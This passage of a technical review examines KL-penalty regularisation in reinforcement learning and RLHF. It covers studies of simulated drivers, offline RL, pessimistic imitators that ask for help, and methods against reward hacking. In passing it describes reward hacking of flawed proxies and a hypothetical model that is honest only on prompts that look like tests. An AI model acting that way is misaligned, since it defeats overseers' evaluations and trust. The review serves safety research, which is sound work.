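Cornelisse and Vinitsky (2024), in *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning*, trained simulated drivers with and without a penalty for departing from human driving. The reference policy imitated 30 minutes of recorded driving. The agents earned a reward only for reaching their destinations. They trained in 200 traffic scenes where copies of the same agent drove every car, and were then tested in 10,000 new scenes. In some tests, the other cars followed the paths human drivers had taken in the recordings.

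The table gives the percentage of cars that reached their goal, collided or left the road. In each pair, the first number is without the penalty and the second is with it.

| Scenes | Other cars | Reached goal | Collided | Left the road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Copies of the agent | 93.4 / 93.4 | 4.0 / 3.0 | 3.1 / 3.5 |
| Unseen | Copies of the agent | 85.7 / 86.7 | 8.9 / 6.4 | 5.9 / 6.7 |
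| Training | Recorded humans | 72.8 / 83.8 | 24.2 / 10.1 | 4.3 / 5.6 |
| Unseen | Recorded humans | 67.4 / 76.3 | 27.3 / 14.7 | 7.0 / 9.3 |

When the agents drove among recorded human drivers, the penalty reduced collisions by about 14 percentage points in the training scenes and 13 in the unseen scenes, so nearly all of the benefit persisted in new scenes. The agents had never trained among human drivers, so the penalty also helped them cope with a new kind of partner.

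However, the change of partner may have brought the agents closer to situations covered by the reference policy's training data. The recorded cars moved as they had around the human demonstrators, whereas copies of a half-trained agent would often have moved in ways no demonstrator saw. These tests therefore show that a penalty can preserve human conventions in new scenes, but they do not show what it does where the reference is uninformative.

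Agents trained with the penalty also inherited one of the reference's weaknesses, leaving the road more often than agents trained without it in all four rows of the table. In unseen scenes, the reference left the road in 15% to 19% of cases, and even replaying the human drivers' estimated actions led off the road more than 12% of the time. Reinforcement learning corrected most, but not all, of these errors.

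Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, repeated the experiment with far more simulated driving, about 20 billion steps, and varied how much human driving the reference had learned from. The reward was now +1 for reaching the destination and −1 for a collision or leaving the road. The table gives the trained policies' failure rates, in percent, when driving among recorded human drivers in 10,000 unseen scenes.

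| Human data behind the reference | All collisions | Collisions the agent caused | Left the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (no penalty) | 2.7 | 2.1 | 0.6 |
| 10 minutes | 3.9 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 30 minutes | 2.0 | 0.7 | 1.4 |
| 3 hours | 1.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| 30 hours | 1.4 | 0.8 | 1.1 |

With 30 minutes of data, the penalty led the agent to cause two-thirds fewer collisions. With 10 minutes, the reduction was smaller and the total number of collisions rose, so by that measure a poorly informed reference was worse than none. All four references again made the agents leave the road more often.

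The remaining collisions were also less severe. Without the penalty, 23.3% of 213 collisions (about 50) involved a change in speed of more than 15 miles per hour, compared with 2.0% of 62 collisions (about 1) with the penalty.

In the 200 most difficult scenes with many interactions between cars, the regularised agents caused collisions 2.1% to 2.8% of the time, up from about 0.7% in the random sample. They still did better than agents trained without the penalty. Cornelisse and colleagues say it is unclear how the reference's entropy affects the result. A reference trained on less data may be more uncertain, less accurate or both, so comparing references trained on 10 minutes and 30 hours of data does not isolate the effect of entropy.

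### The direction of the penalty

Both driving papers penalise KL(π0||π), which averages over the reference's actions, instead of the usual KL(π||π0). The difference is large enough to affect what the driving results say about language models. Maximising E[r(s,a)] − β · KL(π0||π) in a one-step problem gives

π(a|s) = β · π0(a|s) / [c − r(s,a)],

where c is a constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. Applying this formula to the earlier four-action example, with β = 1 and a reward of 3 for D alone, gives quite different results.

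| Reference policy | Measure | Penalty on KL(π\|\|π0) | Penalty on KL(π0\|\|π) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.997 on the harmless action A | Agent picks D | 2% | 67% |
| 0.997 on the harmful action B | Agent picks B | 98% | 33% |
| 0.25 on each action | Agent picks D | 87% | 77% |

Under the driving papers' penalty, the agent mainly has to keep some probability on what the reference often does, and it can put the rest wherever the reward is highest. A confidently wrong reference therefore does less harm than under the usual RLHF penalty, which may help explain how agents learned to drive well from a reference that reached its goal in fewer than half of the unseen scenes. But a well-informed reference also gives less protection against highly rewarded actions that it rarely takes. Success with this penalty is not direct evidence that the usual RLHF penalty would do as well.

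### Policies trained on recordings

Offline reinforcement learning trains a policy on a fixed set of recorded experience without letting it act. These methods usually constrain the policy to stay close to the recorded behaviour, but only in the recorded states. When the trained policy acts, its mistakes can lead it into other states.

Park, Frans and colleagues (2024), in *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?*, measured how much this weakens a policy. They calculated its average squared distance from a near-optimal expert,

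E[(π(s) − π*(s))²],

where π(s) is the policy's action and π*(s) is the expert's. They did this separately for the training states, for held-out states from the same recordings, and for the states that the policy reached by itself. The six tasks included two mazes and the door task from the experiments on variance collapse.

The policies then continued learning from their own experience. In many tasks, the errors in recorded states hardly changed, while the error in states the policy reached by itself fell. The latter error also best predicted how well the policy performed. The policies had apparently learned most of what they could about the recorded states, and failed mainly in states their own actions had led to.

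Park and colleagues added different amounts of noise to an expert's actions while collecting data. Performance generally improved as the noise took the expert into a wider range of states, even though the recorded actions were worse.

They also varied the strength of the constraint toward recorded behaviour. In one maze task, an intermediate strength worked best overall. They report how well the policies performed at each strength, but not how accurate they were in unfamiliar states. It is therefore unclear whether a stronger constraint prevents mistakes in those states or only keeps the policy away from them.

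In another test, the researchers adjusted each action while the policy was running, moving it slightly in the direction that raised its estimated long-term reward, Q(s,a). This often improved performance, so the reward estimates contained useful information that the policy had not learned to use in those states. But the tasks rewarded what the researchers wanted. With a flawed proxy reward, the same adjustment could make an agent worse.

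### Old behaviour after new training

Another way to test persistence is to train a model on a new task and check whether it still behaves as before on old ones. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) fine-tunes safety-trained models on school mathematics. As the KL divergence from the starting model grew, both safety and helpfulness scores fell, though they fell less in larger models. *RL's Razor* (2025) finds a similar relationship for other skills, where KL divergence predicted how much a model forgot, whichever training method the researchers used.

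A model can stay close to its starting point without a KL penalty. *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training* (2025) trained a model on a sequence of tasks using GRPO. Removing the penalty did not increase forgetting, though training became unstable toward the end of the sequence. Reinforcement learning adjusts the probabilities of answers that the model already gives, which tends to keep changes small.

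In supervised fine-tuning, by contrast, the training answers may be ones that the model would rarely have given. *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) combines a KL penalty with replay, which mixes in data similar to the model's earlier training data. With a penalty weight of 0.001, the combination reduced forgetting more than sevenfold without slowing learning of the new task. At 0.01, it prevented nearly all forgetting but slightly slowed the new learning. Replay may account for some of the improvement over ordinary fine-tuning, but the difference between the two weights is evidence that the penalty itself has an effect. The old tasks were familiar to the starting model, so these results are evidence about preserving known behaviour and do not test behaviour in unfamiliar states.

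### Why the penalty is hard to isolate

If a regularised agent behaves well in a new situation, the penalty is only one possible reason. The agent may have learned something from the reward that applies there too. The training data may have included similar situations. The agent may also have kept habits from its starting weights that training never changed. The table lists what each experiment varied and what else could explain its results.

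| Work | What the researchers compared | Other possible explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Nawal and colleagues | Finished models, some with extra refusal training | Each developer's earlier training for chat and tools |
| Kirk and colleagues | Four penalty weights | Quality of the reference on news, runs that missed the optimum |
| Cornelisse and Vinitsky | Penalty and no penalty in unseen scenes | Recorded drivers that resemble the reference's training data |
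| Cornelisse and colleagues | No penalty and four different references | Accuracy of the reference, which changes with its data |
| Park and colleagues | Several strengths of constraint | Coverage of the data, states that each policy reaches |

Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, show how strongly a network's generalisation can affect the outcome. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B to answer multiple-choice questions as one of two characters, each about half the time. "Alice" answers correctly if the prompt begins with the label "Distribution: A" and refuses if it begins with "Distribution: B". "Bob" does the reverse.

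They then trained the model by reinforcement learning only on prompts with the A label. It learned to answer as Alice almost every time. Accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on A prompts and fell from 40% to zero on B prompts, although the questions were identical apart from the label. The model could still answer the questions, but it no longer used the character that answered them under the B label.

A KL penalty might not have prevented this. Raising Alice's share from one half to nearly 100% adds about log 2, or 0.69 nats, to the divergence for each answer. A model could therefore stay within one nat of its reference and still completely lose a skill on inputs outside its reinforcement-learning data. If Alice earned a reward of 1 on every A prompt and Bob earned 0, the optimal policy at β = 0.1 would choose Alice more than 99.9% of the time. At β = 1, it would choose her 73% of the time. If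 that preference carried over fully to B prompts, the model would answer only 27% of them instead of half.

Barzdukas and colleagues also prove a result about characters that earn equal rewards. Let wᵢ be the share of answers from character i, r* the highest average reward that any character earns, and J the current average reward. If characters i and j both earn r*, then in a simplified model of training without a penalty,

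d/dt log(wᵢ/wⱼ) = (wᵢ − wⱼ) · (r* − J).

While some answers still come from worse characters, J is below r*, and the more common of the two best characters becomes more common relative to the other. Under the optimal KL-regularised policy, by contrast, two answers with equal rewards keep the same probability ratio as in the reference. A penalty could therefore preserve a minority disposition, good or bad, that training would otherwise crowd out.

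The reward and penalty can favour one disposition over another only if the two produce different text during training. Suppose one character is honest everywhere and another is honest only on prompts that look like tests. If both give the same answers to every training prompt, they receive the same reward and penalty. Which one appears in a new situation would then depend on how the weight changes generalise. The researchers built these characters deliberately and caution that their examples may not closely resemble natural failures.

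### A comparison that would isolate the penalty

*Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) comes close to the needed comparison. A model first learned from supervised examples of paths between pairs of points in a random graph, and was then trained by reinforcement learning to find paths between some of the pairs. The researchers divided the pairs into four groups by whether they appeared in the supervised data and whether they appeared in the reinforcement-learning data. This separates pairs that were unfamiliar to the reference from pairs on which training never applied the penalty.

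Without a penalty, the model overfitted its reinforcement-learning data and gradually forgot pairs it had learned earlier. A penalty weight of 0.0001 gave the best balance across the four groups. But every pair came from the same kind of task, so the experiment does not test a new kind of situation. The reward was also correct, so the experiment does not test a conflict between the reward and what the designers want. Sorting the pairs by whether they were in the supervised data also does not separate cases where the reference was diffuse from cases where it was confidently wrong.

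A fuller experiment would train copies of one model on the same prompts and reward, using β = 0 and several positive values. Before training, the researchers would collect trusted people's responses to a varied set of test situations. They would then use the reference's entropy and its code length for those responses, measured as described earlier, to sort the situations by whether the reference is informed, diffuse or confidently wrong.

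Half of the situations in each group would go into the reinforcement-learning data, and the other half would be held out for the test. The closed form makes different predictions for the three groups.

| Reference in the test situation | Predicted effect of a larger β if training covered the situation | What a similar effect on held-out situations would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Informed | More of what the trusted people did | Good behaviour spreads through the network |
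| Diffuse | Less influence from the reward, more random choices | The restraint spreads, but without useful guidance |
| Confidently wrong | More of the reference's mistake | Mistakes spread through the network too |

If β made no difference to how the policy behaved in the held-out situations, any good behaviour there would have to come from something else, such as the starting weights or the reward. Runs with β = 0 would help to isolate the penalty's effect, because they have the same starting weights and reward but no penalty.

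A larger β also usually makes the agent learn less from the reward. The researchers should therefore compare agents at the same training reward as well as after the same number of training steps. In long tasks, they should start every agent from the same set of test states, because agents that act freely will reach different states, as the offline policies did.

A second test would vary the reference instead of β. Kang, Wallace and colleagues changed their model's fallback answers by changing only the labels on questions it had found hard. The same technique could produce two references that agree on familiar prompts but differ on unfamiliar ones, where one spreads its probability widely and the other favours a particular mistake. If one agent were trained against each reference, with the same β and from the same third checkpoint, any consistent difference between the agents on unfamiliar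 prompts would have to come through the penalty.

Either test would need several training runs for each setting and a fairly large set of prompts. For instance, detecting a drop in harmful tool calls from 10% to 5% with the usual 80% chance of success would take about 430 independent prompts per setting in each of the three groups. Each group needs its own full set because opposite effects could cancel out in an average over all unfamiliar situations.

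## How should the penalty change where the reference is unsure?

Researchers give opposite answers. Those who want agents to learn quickly weaken the penalty where the reference policy lacks evidence, so that the agent can explore. Those who worry about safety want the agent to be more cautious in the same states, or to stop and ask a person, because the proxy reward is least trustworthy there. Which answer makes sense depends on whether the proxy reward can be trusted in those states.

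### What each answer assumes about the reward

Rudner and colleagues use Gaussian-process reference policies, which become diffuse far from the demonstrations and so loosen the penalty there. This helped a simulated hand learn to open a door. The reward measured progress toward what the researchers wanted, so giving the agent more freedom carried little risk. Cohen and colleagues instead assume that the reward is flawed and that nearly maximal reward is probably a sign of harm.

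Whether to loosen the penalty in an unfamiliar state depends on how much damage a bad action could do relative to the gain from a good one. Suppose the highest-scoring action is a real improvement worth g with probability p, and otherwise exploits an error in the reward and does damage L. Allowing it is worth p·g − (1 − p)·L on average, which is positive only if p > L/(g + L). If the damage would equal the gain, p must exceed 50%. If it would be 100 times the gain, p must exceed 99%. A simulated robot that falls over just starts a new episode, so L is small and loosening the penalty is sensible. An agent with access to a company's database could do much more damage, so p would need to be much higher to justify loosening it.

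The value of p also depends on where the reward comes from. A program that checks proofs is as reliable on unfamiliar theorems as on familiar ones. Kang, Wallace and colleagues found that a learned reward model's scores drift toward a default on unfamiliar inputs, which makes the model less reliable there. The case for loosening the penalty is therefore weakest in ordinary RLHF, where the reference and the reward model may both lack evidence about the same prompt.

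Raising the penalty weight β is a poor way to make the agent cautious in states where the reference is unsure, since it only brings the agent closer to a reference that is uninformative or wrong there. A cautious agent needs a better reference for these states, or the option of not acting.

### An imitator that asks for help

The imitator in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, by Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, has that option. It weights its hypotheses about the demonstrator as an ordinary Bayesian imitator does, but uses them differently:

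1. Rank the hypotheses by weight.
2. Keep a hypothesis if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and everything ranked above it. The designers set α, a small number.
3. Give each action the lowest probability that any of the kept hypotheses gives it.
4. These probabilities usually add up to less than one. With the remaining probability, ask the demonstrator to choose the action.

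Cohen and colleagues call this imitator pessimistic and propose it as the reference policy for a KL penalty. They summarise the new principle as "Don't do anything I mightn't do".

Suppose the imitator has kept three models of the demonstrator, with equal weights, and there are three possible actions.

| | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 | Ask for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.02 | – |
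| Model 2 | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.10 | – |
| Model 3 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.80 | – |
| Average of the models | 0.617 | 0.077 | 0.307 | 0 |
| Minimum of the models | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.83 |

An ordinary Bayesian imitator uses the average, which gives an agent that always takes action 3 a penalty of 1.2 nats. Using the minimum instead raises the penalty to 3.9 nats, and the imitator would ask for help 83% of the time.

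Disagreement between the models causes the requests, not how widely each model spreads its probability. If all three models gave each action a probability of one third, the minima would add up to one and the imitator would make no requests. The imitator can therefore distinguish a demonstrator who acts in many acceptable ways from one it cannot predict.

The option to ask matters as much as the lower probabilities. Suppose β = 1 and the proxy reward is 3 for action 3 and 0 for the others. With the average as its reference, the optimal agent takes action 3 about 90% of the time. With the minimum, an agent that has to act still takes it 73% of the time, because the three small probabilities are rescaled to sum to one. If asking is a fourth action with a reference probability of 0.83 and no reward, the agent takes action 3 only 29% of the time and asks 60% of the time.

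In the power plant example, the hypothesis that the operator pulls the lever once the red light comes on had a weight of 0.001. If α is below 0.001, the imitator keeps both this hypothesis and the one that the operator follows the manual. No action has positive probability under both, so every action's minimum probability is zero, and the imitator asks the operator what to do. If the operator follows the manual, that one answer rules out the lever hypothesis. If an agent pulled the lever without asking, its penalty would be infinite instead of 6.9 nats.

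### What the pessimistic imitator guarantees

The guarantee holds if the true demonstrator τ is always among the kept hypotheses. According to *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, the probability of this is at least 1 − α/w(τ), where w(τ) is the demonstrator's initial weight. The imitator's probability for each action is then never higher than the demonstrator's, because it is a minimum over a set that includes the demonstrator. Every log-ratio in the KL divergence is therefore at least as large against the imitator as against the demonstrator, which gives

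KL(π||τ) ≤ KL(π||π0).

Theorem 4 of Cohen and colleagues implies that a KL budget of b nats relative to the imitator also limits the divergence from the real demonstrator to b nats. An ordinary imitator does not guarantee this. If the demonstrator would never take some action, an agent within the budget will never take it either.

The result also blocks the construction behind their Theorem 1, which added hypotheses of the form "behave normally until something new happens, then maximise reward". An extra hypothesis raises the average probability of the actions it predicts, but it cannot raise the minimum.

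Extra hypotheses lead to more requests for help, so α has to be large enough to exclude the far-fetched ones. Suppose earlier observations have given the true demonstrator half the total weight. With α = 0.005, the true demonstrator stays among the kept hypotheses with probability at least 99%. A variant that needs 30 more bits of code has about a billionth of the weight of the hypothesis it copies, so the imitator discards it. But if the demonstrator would change behaviour after the new event, the true hypothesis is one of those discarded variants, and the guarantee does not apply.

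An agent can cause harm even when the guarantee holds. A budget of 5 nats would let it always take an action that the demonstrator takes 0.7% of the time. The agent can also use its budget to avoid asking for help. In the three-model example, never asking adds at least 1.8 nats (−log 0.17) of divergence per decision, so a 20-nat budget covers up to 11 decisions. Cohen and colleagues let the designers choose how much utility an interrupted task is worth. If they choose zero, the agent has an incentive to act whenever its budget allows.

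### How often would it ask?

A system that always asked would be safe but useless. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* proves that if θ is the probability of asking at a given step, the expected sum of θ³ over all time is at most

|A| · α⁻³ · (24/w(τ) + 12),

where |A| is the number of possible actions. The requests must therefore become rarer, but they need not stop. If θ fell as 1/√t, for example, the sum of its cubes would be finite, and the imitator would ask about 2,000 times in the first million steps.

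The paper illustrates the method with a travel agency employee who chooses restaurants for three fussy clients. Each recommendation consists of four yes-or-no features, such as whether the restaurant has a Michelin star. The imitator considers 531,441 models of the employee, with α set to 10⁻¹⁴. A client leaves after clear evidence that someone is getting their tastes wrong. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, the imitator asked for help about 487 times per run, and no client left. Only about 12,300 steps per run called for a recommendation, so it asked for help on roughly 4% of those.

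If the models start with equal weights, the theoretical bound for this example is about 2 × 10⁵⁰, which is too large to be of much use in predicting the number of requests in practice. The example is also easy because the true model is on the list and the clients' tastes never change, so the imitator doesn't face a new kind of situation after it has learned.

Nobody can yet run this method on a language model, and Cohen and colleagues describe a tractable version as an open problem. They suggest that an ensemble of models might approximate the set of kept hypotheses, but are reluctant to recommend one where a catastrophe is possible unless there is a strong argument that it covers all the plausible hypotheses. Their caution seems right, because the ensembles that Rudner and colleagues tested agreed in some unfamiliar regions, and where every member makes the same mistake, the minimum has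 that mistake too.

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* reviews several experiments in which simpler imitators asked for help, including one that deferred to the demonstrator when the members of an ensemble disagreed. The imitators made few serious mistakes and needed few labels. But all of these experiments used environments that restart after a failure.

### Switching to a broader reference

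*Demonstration-Guided Reinforcement Learning with Learned Skills* (Pertsch, Lee et al., 2021) introduces SkiLD, a method that loosens the penalty in unfamiliar states without removing it. SkiLD uses two reference policies. One imitates a few demonstrations of the task, and the other imitates a large collection of recordings from other tasks. Both assign probabilities to "skills", which are sequences of ten actions.

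A small classifier estimates the probability D(s) that a state resembles the demonstrations. The agent then maximises

r̃ − β₁ · D(s) · KL(π||π_demo) − β₂ · [1 − D(s)] · KL(π||π_broad).

The agent stays near the demonstrations where D(s) is close to 1, and near the broader reference where D(s) is close to 0. The broader reference still excludes most useless movements, but it lets the agent try many skills.

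Experiments by Pertsch and colleagues support switching between the two references. In a simulated kitchen, a robot arm had to complete four jobs in order, with 20 demonstrations and 603 other recordings to learn from. Learning failed when they used the demonstration-based reference in every state, because the agent followed it where it was wrong. Learning also failed when they used only the broader reference. In a separate comparison, an agent with only the broader reference learned well when the recordings suited the task but struggled when they did not.

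SkiLD also draws the agent back toward familiar states. The term r̃ is a weighted sum of the task reward and a bonus:

r̃ = (1 − κ) · r + κ · log[D(s)/(1 − D(s))].

*CEIP* (2022) compares SkiLD with a related method and interprets D(s) as confidence in the demonstration-based reference. It notes that the bonus drives the agent toward states where this confidence is high. Removing the bonus slowed learning in the kitchen environment.

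This kind of bonus can offset the agent's incentive to seek states where the reference is diffuse. In the earlier two-room example with β = 1, a decision in the unfamiliar room was worth 1.73 more than one in the familiar room. Suppose D is 0.9 in the familiar room and 0.1 in the unfamiliar one, and κ = 0.3. Scaling down the task reward cuts the unfamiliar room's advantage to about 1.02, while the bonus is worth 1.32 more in the familiar room. The optimal agent would then have no reason to seek out the unfamiliar room.

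Whether this works depends on the classifier. In a maze, its output matched the area that the demonstrations covered, and the agent switched references in the right places. But Pertsch and colleagues trained the classifier to distinguish the demonstrations from the broader recordings, and they drew the states for the maze check by following the broader reference. They did not test the classifier in states unlike both datasets, which it could confidently assign to either one. The tasks also rewarded exactly what the researchers wanted, so they offer no evidence about what a looser penalty does when the reward is flawed.

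### Returning to a trusted controller

Rana, Dasagi and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian Controller Fusion*, do the opposite and rely more on the reference in unfamiliar states. Their reference is a hand-written robot controller, which is slow but safe. They train ten copies of the agent and treat disagreement between them as a sign that the state is unfamiliar. The robot's action comes from multiplying two Gaussian distributions, one for the controller and one for the ten copies combined. The mean of the product is

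μ = (μ_agent · σ²_controller + μ_controller · σ²_agent) / (σ²_controller + σ²_agent).

Suppose the agent's mean action is to drive at a speed of 1, the controller's is to stop, and the controller's variance is 0.25. If the copies agree and their variance is 0.01, the robot drives at 0.96. If they disagree and their variance is 1, it slows to 0.2.

This resembles a KL penalty whose weight, β, rises with the agent's uncertainty. The optimal KL-regularised policy is also a product of two factors, the reference and exp(Q/β). A larger β flattens exp(Q/β), just as disagreement flattens the agent's distribution here.

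The experiments tested the method in states the agent had not seen. In the navigation tasks, a robot had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles. In the reaching tasks, an arm had to reach a point while staying in positions from which it could easily move further.

| Test | Measure | Controller alone | Agent alone | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation, training layouts | Path efficiency, 0 to 1 | 0.30 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
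| Navigation, unseen layout | Path efficiency, 0 to 1 | 0.27 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Reaching, unseen goals in simulation | Success rate | 100% | 80% | 100% |
| Reaching, real arm | Success rate | 98.2% | 78.6% | 98.2% |

Each success rate for the simulated arm comes from only ten trials. In a real office, the agent alone crashed on both routes, but the combined system finished them in 135 and 117 seconds, about half the controller's times. Disagreement between the copies was high at a point where the agent alone had failed, so the signal worked where it was needed.

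An ordinary KL penalty toward the same controllers did much worse in training. With this penalty, the agent improved on the navigation controller by 21%, compared with 116% for the new method, and learned nothing useful in the reaching task. The penalty also pulled the agent toward a mediocre controller in states where it had already learned better actions.

These results depend on a reference that stays safe in situations new to the agent. The navigation controller steers away from whatever its laser scanner detects, so it needs no demonstrations of a particular office. Rana and colleagues tried a simpler controller that could not avoid obstacles and judged it unsuitable for training a real robot. A reference trained to imitate recorded behaviour may be as unreliable as the agent in a new situation, and returning to it would then help little.

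The method has weaknesses too. Early in training, all ten copies sometimes gave outputs close to zero, so they appeared to agree before they had learned anything. If the controller confidently steers left around an obstacle and the agent confidently steers right, averaging their actions could steer straight into it. The method also doesn't protect against reward hacking that all ten copies have learned, because their agreement leaves the agent in control.

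Safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping (SPIBB), which learns from a fixed set of recordings, has a simpler rule for returning to a baseline. It counts how often the recordings contain each action in each state. Where the count is below a threshold, the new policy keeps the baseline's probability for that action and can change only the others. With a threshold of 20, it could change the probability of an action that appears 500 times in a state, but not of one that appears three times. Counting works when the same states recur, but two long conversations are almost never identical, so a language model would need a measure of similarity, as it would for a Gaussian process.

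### Raising the penalty on harmful examples

The penalty in *Learning to Stay Safe* depends on predicted harm instead of uncertainty. The method applies to supervised fine-tuning. A "safety critic" gives each batch of training examples a score s between 0 and 1, and the weight of the KL term is

β = β_min + (β_max − β_min) · s.

The ordinary training loss has weight 1 − β. If β is limited to between 0.1 and 0.9, for example, the ratio of the KL weight to the loss weight rises from 0.11 on a harmless batch to 9 on a clearly harmful one.

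The paper tests two critics: a language model that judges generated answers, and a simple classifier that examines the reference model's internal activations before that model generates any text. On held-out examples, the classifier scored a randomly chosen harmful input higher than a randomly chosen harmless one more than 90% of the time.

The researchers then fine-tuned five models on 300 harmful examples. About 97% of attacks succeeded after ordinary fine-tuning, compared with 4% to 14% after constrained fine-tuning, an existing defence, and 2% to 9% with the adaptive penalty. On five collections of harmful requests, the average harmfulness score was 0.629 after ordinary fine-tuning, 0.089 after constrained fine-tuning and 0.065 with the adaptive penalty. Constrained fine-tuning, which does not use a critic, therefore achieved most of the improvement over ordinary fine-tuning.

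A safety-trained reference usually refuses harmful requests, so this method strengthens the penalty mainly where the reference is informed. It could fail badly on a new kind of harm, because if the critic fails to detect the harm, s is close to 0 and the penalty is weakest. The paper shows, under simplified assumptions, that the resulting loss is at most proportional to the critic's average error, but a low average can hide large errors on rare inputs. A designer worried about unfamiliar states could make the critic output a high score whenever its estimate is uncertain, though this would slow learning on harmless but unusual data.

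### Reducing the influence of an unreliable reward

Other methods leave the KL penalty unchanged and estimate where the reward is unreliable. Their effect is similar to strengthening the penalty. If a method shrinks the reward differences in a one-step problem to a fifth of their size, the optimal policy is the same as if β were five times larger. The policy then stays closer to the reference, so these methods help only if the reference is reasonable in the states where the reward is unreliable.

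A common approach is to train several reward models and trust the reward less when they disagree. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes earlier experiments in which ensembles reduced reward hacking, but policies still exploited misleading features that all the models rewarded.

The paper's own method, SignCert-PO, needs only one reward model. As in GRPO, training makes a reply more likely if its reward is above the average for its group and less likely if it is below. The method asks how much the last layer of the reward model would have to change before a reply moved to the other side of the average. This distance is

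Δ = |A| / ‖h − h̄‖,

where A is the reply's reward minus the average, h is the reward model's internal description of the reply, and h̄ is the average description for the group. Training then multiplies the reply's influence by 1 − ε/Δ, where ε is the size of error that the designers want to guard against.

Suppose two replies both score 0.5 above the average, but one has an ordinary description, at a distance of 1 from h̄, and the other has an unusual one, at a distance of 4. Their values of Δ are 0.5 and 0.125. With ε = 0.1, the ordinary reply keeps 80% of its influence and the unusual one keeps 20%. For a reply with the same score at a distance of 8, the factor would be −0.6, so training would make that reply less likely even though it scored above average.

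In tests on summarisation and instruction following, SignCert-PO beat the alternatives in most settings, as scored by a separate "gold" reward model. But it compares each reply only with other replies to the same prompt. If the prompt is unfamiliar, all the replies may be equally far from the reward model's training data but close to one another, so the method would detect nothing unusual.

In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) train the reward model to compress each reply into a short internal description that keeps only what is relevant to human preferences. They then penalise replies whose descriptions are far from those of the reference policy's usual replies. They use the Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how much the reference's descriptions vary in each direction. If the standard deviation is 1 in one direction and 0.1 in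 another, a shift of 3 in the first counts the same as a shift of 0.3 in the second.

Across four language models and 15 datasets, reward-hacked replies were extreme outliers on this measure, while normal replies from the trained policy stayed close to the reference's. This is a useful test of the signal because the reference rarely produced the hacked replies. Like the occupancy penalties described earlier, the method allows many changes of wording that a token-level KL penalty would discourage. It could still penalise a real improvement that is unlike anything the reference produces, and on an unfamiliar prompt the reference's own replies may be a poor standard.

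### Which signals have researchers tested?

The schemes respond to different kinds of uncertainty, so a success for one is weak evidence for another.

| Work | Signal | Response | Test of the signal in unfamiliar states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues | Disagreement between models of the demonstrator | Lower reference probabilities, ask for help | None, because no practical version exists |
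| Pertsch and colleagues | Similarity to the demonstrations | Switch to a broader reference | Only in states like the broader recordings |
| Rana and colleagues | Disagreement between copies of the agent | Rely on a hand-written controller | New simulated settings and real robots |
| *Learning to Stay Safe* | Predicted harmfulness | Raise the KL weight | Held-out harmful and harmless inputs |
| *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* | Sensitivity of the reward to small errors | Reduce or reverse the update | New replies to standard kinds of prompt |
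| Miao and colleagues | Distance from the reference's replies | Reduce the reward | Reward-hacked replies on 15 datasets |

A designer could combine two of these signals, one for the reference and one for the reward. If the models of the demonstrator disagree but the reward is an exact check, such as whether a program passes a complete set of tests in a sandbox, the agent can safely explore under a broader reference. If the models agree but the reward is doubtful, the agent should stay close to the reference. If both the reference and the reward are doubtful, changing β cannot supply the missing information, and the agent should ask for help or take a fixed safe action.

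For a language model, the fixed action could be to decline a tool call or ask the user a question. Designers could limit the penalty for such an action in every state by mixing it into the reference with a probability of 10%. An agent that always took it would then incur at most 2.3 nats per decision, and the penalty for any other action would rise by only about 0.1 nats. This needs no measure of uncertainty, but it gives the agent no reason to ask in the right states. The reward would have to do that, for example by deducting more for a wrong action than for a question.
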